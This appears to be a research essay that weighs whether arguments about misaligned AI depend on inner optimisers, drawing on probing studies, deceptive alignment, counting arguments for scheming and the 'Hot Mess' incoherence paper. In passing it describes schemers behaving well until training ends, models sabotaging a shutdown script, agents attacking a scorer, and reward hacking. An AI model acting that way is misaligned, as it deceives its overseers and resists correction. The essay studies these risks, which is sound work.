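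Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such measures can be useful, and recommend that researchers also watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. I think they are right that a score is meaningless until we choose the variables and possible goals. But once we have chosen them, how well each goal predicts the agent's behaviour is an empirical fact. For example, "move right" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "get the coin" does.

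Looking for the goal inside the network may not avoid these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same goal can take entirely different forms in different systems, so a probe trained on some may fail on others. A system's goal may also depend partly on its surroundings. A mouse that has learned to search for cheese may represent only "something yellow", and we call its goal cheese because the yellow things in its maze are cheese. The maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem may be another example, since nothing in its training required it to represent the shape of the line.

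They also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. With enough networks to give reliable results, the probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because the experiment compared the raw weights of many separate networks. Researchers usually probe the activations of a single network, where a signal is more likely to keep the same meaning. In the Sokoban network, probes of activations found planned routes, and changing the signals changed the route.

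### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (first released in February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters. At each step, they gave the model a text map of a grid showing walls, the agent's position and a goal square, and asked it for the next move on a shortest route.

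The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit like the CoinRun agent's.

However, useless keys distracted the model. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually bring progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. On the dispositions account, we would expect this if the model's bundle of tendencies included one to pick up keys even when they don't help it reach the goal.

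The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, the best probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly. Its reconstructions were imprecise, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

If the model acts on a blurred map, some of its mistakes may be sensible moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues infer that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures. But between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map, depending on the grid's size, were right on the real grid. Overall, the real grid usually accounted for the model's moves at least as well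 as the reconstructed map did, so it isn't clear that the probe found the map the model was using.

The researchers used another probe to test for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. It was much less accurate over longer stretches, predicting the first five moves correctly in at best 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. For stretches of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The researchers think reasoning shifts the model's attention from the overall route to the immediate move.

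The researchers also tested whether the model uses this information by copying activations from one run into another (activation patching). They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids with the agent or the goal in different positions, so that the best moves differed, and kept only the pairs in which the model made a good move in both grids. If a layer held the goal's position and the model used it, copying that layer's activations into the other run should have changed the move. The move never changed in 456 trials, each of which patched a single layer.

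Copying all the layers at once did change the move. But doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is much like giving the model a different grid, and doing it just before the answer comes close to copying the decision. So we learn little from this success about how the model represents its goal. The failures with single layers don't show that it lacks a representation of the goal either, because the researchers tried only three layers and the information may be spread over several. The researchers describe the causal link between what the probes read and what the model does as an open problem.

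Even a successful intervention would have answered only part of the question. The prompt specified the goal square, so changing the model's representation of it would have shown how the model follows an instruction. The attraction to useless keys is more likely to be something training left in the network, but the patching experiments moved only the agent and the goal square.

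## Which arguments about misaligned goals depend on an inner optimiser?

The Keys and Chests agent collected more keys than it could use, so we can tell that it pursued the wrong thing without finding a search inside it. The best-known arguments about misaligned AI reach stronger conclusions, such as that a system will hide its goals during training or pursue them even if people die as a result. We can test whether such an argument depends on an inner optimiser by replacing each premise that a network searches using an explicit objective with the weaker claim that the network behaves as if it had a stable goal. If the conclusion still follows, the argument doesn't depend on an inner optimiser.

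### Deceptive alignment

In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimiser that does well in training only to protect an objective of its own. They call this deceptive alignment. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training produces a network that searches for actions that serve an objective it represents.
2. This objective differs from the base objective and covers what happens after future parameter updates.
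3. The network understands that training is selecting it, and roughly what for.
4. The network expects the threat of modification to end.

All four premises are about what is inside the network. Suppose the warehouse robot's own objective is to stack parcels against a red wall, but its developers reward it for taking them to the loading bay. Training will last another 100 days, and the robot will then work unchanged for 1,000. If it stacks parcels at the wall today, training will change its objective tomorrow, so it gets one day of stacking. A robot that can work this out will take parcels to the loading bay until training ends, so that it can stack them at the wall for the next 1,000 days.

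A robot that merely behaves as if it wanted parcels at the red wall would take them there on the first day, and training would correct it. If it goes to the loading bay throughout training, its behaviour gives no sign of any goal other than delivering parcels. A lookup table could list "loading bay" for every day of training and "red wall" for every day afterwards, but nothing in training would favour the later entries. In the original argument, the robot's reasoning explains why it behaves well in training and badly later. Without that reasoning, we have no explanation, so deceptive alignment does depend on internal structure.

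The search can extend beyond a single forward pass. A reasoning model could compare one day with 1,000 in the text it writes before acting, as long as the preference for the red wall came from its parameters.

### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, which is roughly a model that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His counting argument runs as follows:

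1. The model is very capable, understands that it is in training, and gets high reward because it pursues some goal.
2. A great many long-term goals would lead such a model to scheme, but a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
3. Unless we have reason to think that training avoids schemers, the larger number of scheming goals makes scheming a serious possibility.

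The first two premises are about the model's internal structure, since the model has to use its goal when it reasons about its training. A model that wanted parcels at a red wall and one that wanted as many paper clips as possible would both conclude that they should behave well for now. The third premise is about what training tends to produce.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show how the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and more than 10 to the power of 430 million ways to assign sums to them that agree with every example. Nearly all of these give wrong answers for most other pairs. Counting them would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but trained networks do generalise.

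Training can also reach networks that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do nearly perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks usually had parameters close to those of the networks that ordinary training finds, which generalise well.

Belrose and Pope object to using the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless we have reason to favour some of them. The result depends on how we divide the possibilities. Scheming gets a probability of 50% if we list only "schemes" and "doesn't scheme", but 10% if we split "doesn't scheme" into nine kinds of honest model. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is very low, perhaps 0.1%.

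One reply in the comments is to count settings of the parameters instead of the functions they produce. If programs are 10 bits long, a rule that needs 3 bits leaves 7 free, so 128 programs implement it. Only 2 programs implement a rule that needs 9 bits, so a random program is 64 times as likely to implement the simpler rule. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, because the rule for addition is simpler than a list of arbitrary sums. But this doesn't rule out scheming. A model that schemes can do well in training with any goal, so the simplest goal that fits the training data need not be the one the developers intended.

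The commenter who makes this reply concedes that deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its lies. This could make scheming less likely if training favours quick programs, as Vendrov's argument about limited computation suggests. Another commenter objects that once we weight each possibility by how likely training is to find it, the counting adds nothing. That seems right, and it means the dispute is about what training favours. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) allows for this in its general form of the argument, which applies only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

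Carlsmith defends a weaker version, in which the number of scheming goals is a reason to take scheming seriously but not to expect it. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. If we then learned that he played golf last week, even though the city has more cinemas than golf courses, we would still know little about his taste in food. Carlsmith thinks that networks' success at generalising is likewise little evidence about whether they scheme, unless someone can show that whatever makes them generalise also makes them less likely to scheme.

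### A goal slot or a pattern of behaviour

Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental variables, the ones that explain the rest. Suppose a network keeps its goal in one place, a "goal slot", and has a separate engine that can pursue whatever goal is stored there. The goal would then explain the behaviour, so we might be entitled to count goals even if we can't count behaviours.

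Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental "goal realism". They defend goal reductionism, the view that a network's "goal" is only our name for a set of learned dispositions. On this view, we should predict a network's goals from the behaviour in its training data, though they admit that this leaves open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

Millidge argues that fully separating a goal from the means of achieving it is inefficient. A delivery robot with a slot that could hold any goal would also have to keep the knowledge needed to hide parcels or build towers from them, and it couldn't specialise in deliveries. But partial separation can be useful when the goal varies during training. Saparov's team trained transformers to search graphs, with a new goal for each problem, and the transformers learned a method that works for any goal point in the graph. Training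 is less likely to produce a goal slot when the goal is always the same.

Belrose and Pope also argue that we might not be able to tell what a system pursues from its inner objective. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate N operating plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system searches by an explicit criterion, but with a very large N it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than ingenious ways to prevent lawsuits.

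The planner is a good counterexample to the idea that internal search is enough for coherent pursuit of a goal, an idea Hubinger and colleagues had left open. It is weaker evidence that internal search can't be dangerous, because the classifier recognises only simple features of past plans. A planner that predicted and scored the consequences of each plan might rate blackmail highly if blackmail really would prevent lawsuits.

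The two views of goals also affect what we should expect from training. Belrose and Pope say that networks favour functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. They say a schemer, by contrast, has to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after that sign. So whether a schemer continues smoothly from how it was in training depends on whether we describe its actions or its goal.

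Carlsmith accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a thin sense. But he thinks people have goals in a thicker sense, as when someone books a flight because they want to go to New York and represent how the flight will get them there. His argument depends on models having goals of this kind, which guide reasoning about means, but it doesn't require each goal to be stored in a separate place where we could swap it for another.

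### Unintended drives and selected behaviour

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises their thesis as follows. Methods like today's would give AIs preferences very different from ours, and once these AIs were more powerful than us, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay complains that the book doesn't lay out its premises cleanly, but we can reconstruct them roughly:

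1. Many different sets of drives would make a system do well in training.
2. Training selects for doing well, so it may instil drives that the developers didn't intend.
3. In new circumstances, these drives lead to different results from the intended ones.
4. A system more capable than people pursues its drives effectively enough to overcome human resistance.

The first three premises still hold after the substitution. The CoinRun agent acquired an unintended tendency to move right, which led it past the coin whether or not it searched internally. The comparison with evolution that the book relies on doesn't require an explicit objective either, and Barnett doubts that people have one.

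The fourth premise requires more, because to overcome people who are trying to stop it, a system has to find methods that nobody rewarded in training. A solid wall could stop the CoinRun agent, because a tendency to move right doesn't include finding a way round. Search is the most obvious way to find such methods, although some of the search could happen in written reasoning or in software around the network.

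The first premise also raises the counting problem again. The book's website explains why an AI would pursue something other than its training target with the heading "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay writes that the CoinRun agent learned to seek the coin once researchers moved it in a few per cent of training levels, although countless odd rules would have fitted those levels equally well. So the existence of many alternatives doesn't show that training will find one of them.

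Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a more neutral account, the behavioural selection model, in 2025. It treats a trained AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the AI's behaviour. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it produces leads to the pattern being selected. To predict an AI's motivations, we should therefore work out which patterns would cause themselves to be selected. These include patterns that aim at reward, at selection itself, or at influence for some later purpose (schemers), as well as mixtures of narrower drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

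In Christiano's loading-bay example, a pattern that aims at delivery gets 98 rewards in 100 deliveries, and one that aims at detection by the camera gets 100. In a very simple model, each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its success rate. After 100 rounds, the second pattern's influence relative to the first's will have increased by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5. The calculation would be the same if the second pattern were a habit of turning each parcel to face the camera. To predict whether training will produce the aim or the habit, we would also need to know which patterns training can easily reach.

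| Argument | What it assumes about the inside | If the network only behaves as if it had a stable goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Search, an objective of its own, and knowledge of its training | Fails: we can't explain why the network waits |
| Carlsmith's counting argument | Goals that guide reasoning about training; no particular form of search | Loses most of its force |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Lasting drives and the ability to find new means | Unintended drives survive; overcoming human resistance needs flexible planning |
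| Behavioural selection | Computations of any kind that influence behaviour | Survives, but its prediction of schemers needs reasoning about selection |

### Do models fail consistently?

Even the weaker wording assumes that a system's goal is stable. If a model made a different mistake each time, its mistakes would not add up to the pursuit of anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent the errors of language models are. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to disconnection. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into two parts:

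error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose a model picks the right option half the time and one particular wrong option the other half. We can write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1). The squared error is 0 for a right answer and 1² + 1² = 2 for a wrong one, so it averages 1. The average answer is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from the right answer, the squared bias, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each answer is also at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5, half of the average error.

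| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first and last models are equally changeable, since each gives its usual answer nine times out of ten. But the more accurate one gets a much higher incoherence score, because in this simple case the score equals the model's accuracy. The main results use a logarithmic measure of error instead of a squared one, but Hägele and colleagues report that both measures gave similar patterns.

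The researchers' most robust finding was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions tend to call for more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more inconsistent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, though accuracy was similar. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a smaller effect and usually made errors more consistent.

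*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer one could make more of them plausible. This would be a property of the question, whichever model answered it. The correlation would remain, but we would learn less from it about how the models work.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed about the same or rose with model size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step of its descent to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the size of these networks increased, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers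 infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper compares training a network to predict an optimiser's next step with training a mesa-optimiser, but such a network need not weigh possible steps against each other. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critic who writes as RobertM argues that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a capable system with the wrong goal would behave.

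### What the measure leaves out

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a problem with the results on model size. When a model answers with a single letter, the logarithmic version of the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
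| Five hard questions | Always the same wrong answer | Right 9 times in 10 |
| Five easy questions | Right 8 times in 10 | Always right |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 5 |
| Error-incoherence | About 17% | About 100% |

The large model changes its answer half as often, but its score is nearly six times as high. Graham's team tried four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. This undermines the claim that larger models can be less coherent, at least for multiple-choice questions. It doesn't explain the finding about reasoning length, because models are less accurate on questions that make them reason longer, which would tend to lower the score.

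The score also doesn't measure how much error there is. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is incoherent, but it could still be very good at achieving its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replies that the few times such a model pursued the wrong thing, it wouldn't consistently pursue the same wrong thing. RobertM also says that the paper more or less rules out deceptive schemers by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. But a schemer that behaves well in tests makes no such errors there, so the measure could detect it only after it started misbehaving.

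In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues say their framework limits what they can measure about hidden objectives, because it needs a known correct answer. They also say their results make reward hacking and badly specified training goals relatively more important, since a model can pursue those consistently. This concern fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that there are different kinds of incoherence, with different causes and remedies.

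Inconsistent answers need not mean inconsistent goals, because, as Graham's team point out, a coherent model may vary its answers when the question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the options. In one well-known test, models appeared to protect themselves by sabotaging a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.

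The team therefore wrote 175 questions meant to be unambiguous and, because of their stakes or possible answers, hard to be indifferent about. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Another version, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when a user asked who the model was.

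These fine-tuned models are a standard way to study misalignment, but they contradict themselves, so a high rate of harmful answers doesn't show that a model has a stable harmful goal. Nor does the consistency of the ordinary models show that they have stable goals. The questions cover the kind of behaviour that developers train most carefully, and a model could give the same safe answer every time just because training reinforced that answer.

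### Are optimisers too rare to arise?

"The Hot Mess of AI" also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule. Hägele and colleagues say that systems that optimise a fixed loss are "measure zero" in the space of all dynamical systems, so a system drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them.

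But training doesn't draw at random. In the line-fitting example, ŷ = 2x + 3 is a single point among all the possible values of w and b, so it has measure zero too. Gradient descent still covered three quarters of the distance to it in two steps. In a rebuttal included in RobertM's post, Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that do arithmetic or write grammatical English are also measure zero. Training has nevertheless produced language models that do both.

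Sohl-Dickstein accepts the rebuttal and says that this was the point, since almost any useful property takes hard work to train into a system. This much weaker claim applies equally to pursuing goals reliably and to having the goal the developers intended, so it gives no reason to expect training to achieve one before the other. Sohl-Dickstein adds that companies work to reduce their models' total error, not to change the share that comes from variance. But a long task leaves little room for inconsistency, so training on long tasks should still push models towards pursuing some goal reliably.

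The measure-zero claim, that most systems don't optimise anything, has the same form as the strict counting argument for scheming, which is based on the claim that most goals lead to scheming. If we reject the counting argument because training doesn't sample goals at random, we should also reject the measure-zero claim, because training doesn't sample systems at random either.

### Reading or replacing an objective

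If a network stored its goal in one separate place, developers could make the network safe by reading the goal and, if necessary, replacing it. In 2022, Wentworth proposed a method of this kind called retargeting the search. Researchers would find a general-purpose search inside a network, find the network's own representation of what the researchers want, and point the search at it. The method works only if the network contains such a search, a target that researchers can change without disturbing the rest of the network, and a usable representation of the new target.

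The Sokoban network meets the first condition best, but it seems to have no separate goal to change, because the numbers that make up a route also determine which route the network takes. Researchers might have to alter many of the kernels that start, extend and weaken routes to give it a different goal, such as keeping boxes away from the target squares. That would be closer to retraining the network than to replacing a stored goal.

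Reading an objective correctly might not be enough either. An inspector who examined the hospital planner would find a criterion that favours avoiding lawsuits, and might approve it. To discover that the planner would stop all operations, the inspector would also have to know which plans the language model proposes and which of them the classifier misjudges. In a reasoning model, some of the relevant criteria may be in the transcript and differ between conversations.

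Failing to find an objective inside a network wouldn't show that the network is safe, because a collection of habits can still direct its behaviour towards the wrong thing. Varied training levels and tests in changed environments are more useful for such a network than a search for a stored objective. Researchers got the CoinRun agent to seek the coin by varying its training levels, without having to locate its goal.

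A deceptively aligned network that waits for training to end would pass the behavioural tests, so developers would need evidence from its activations or its written reasoning. If they found a candidate objective, they could change it and check whether the network's plans changed across many tasks, including long ones. If only the next action changed, they might have altered the network's decision without changing its goal.
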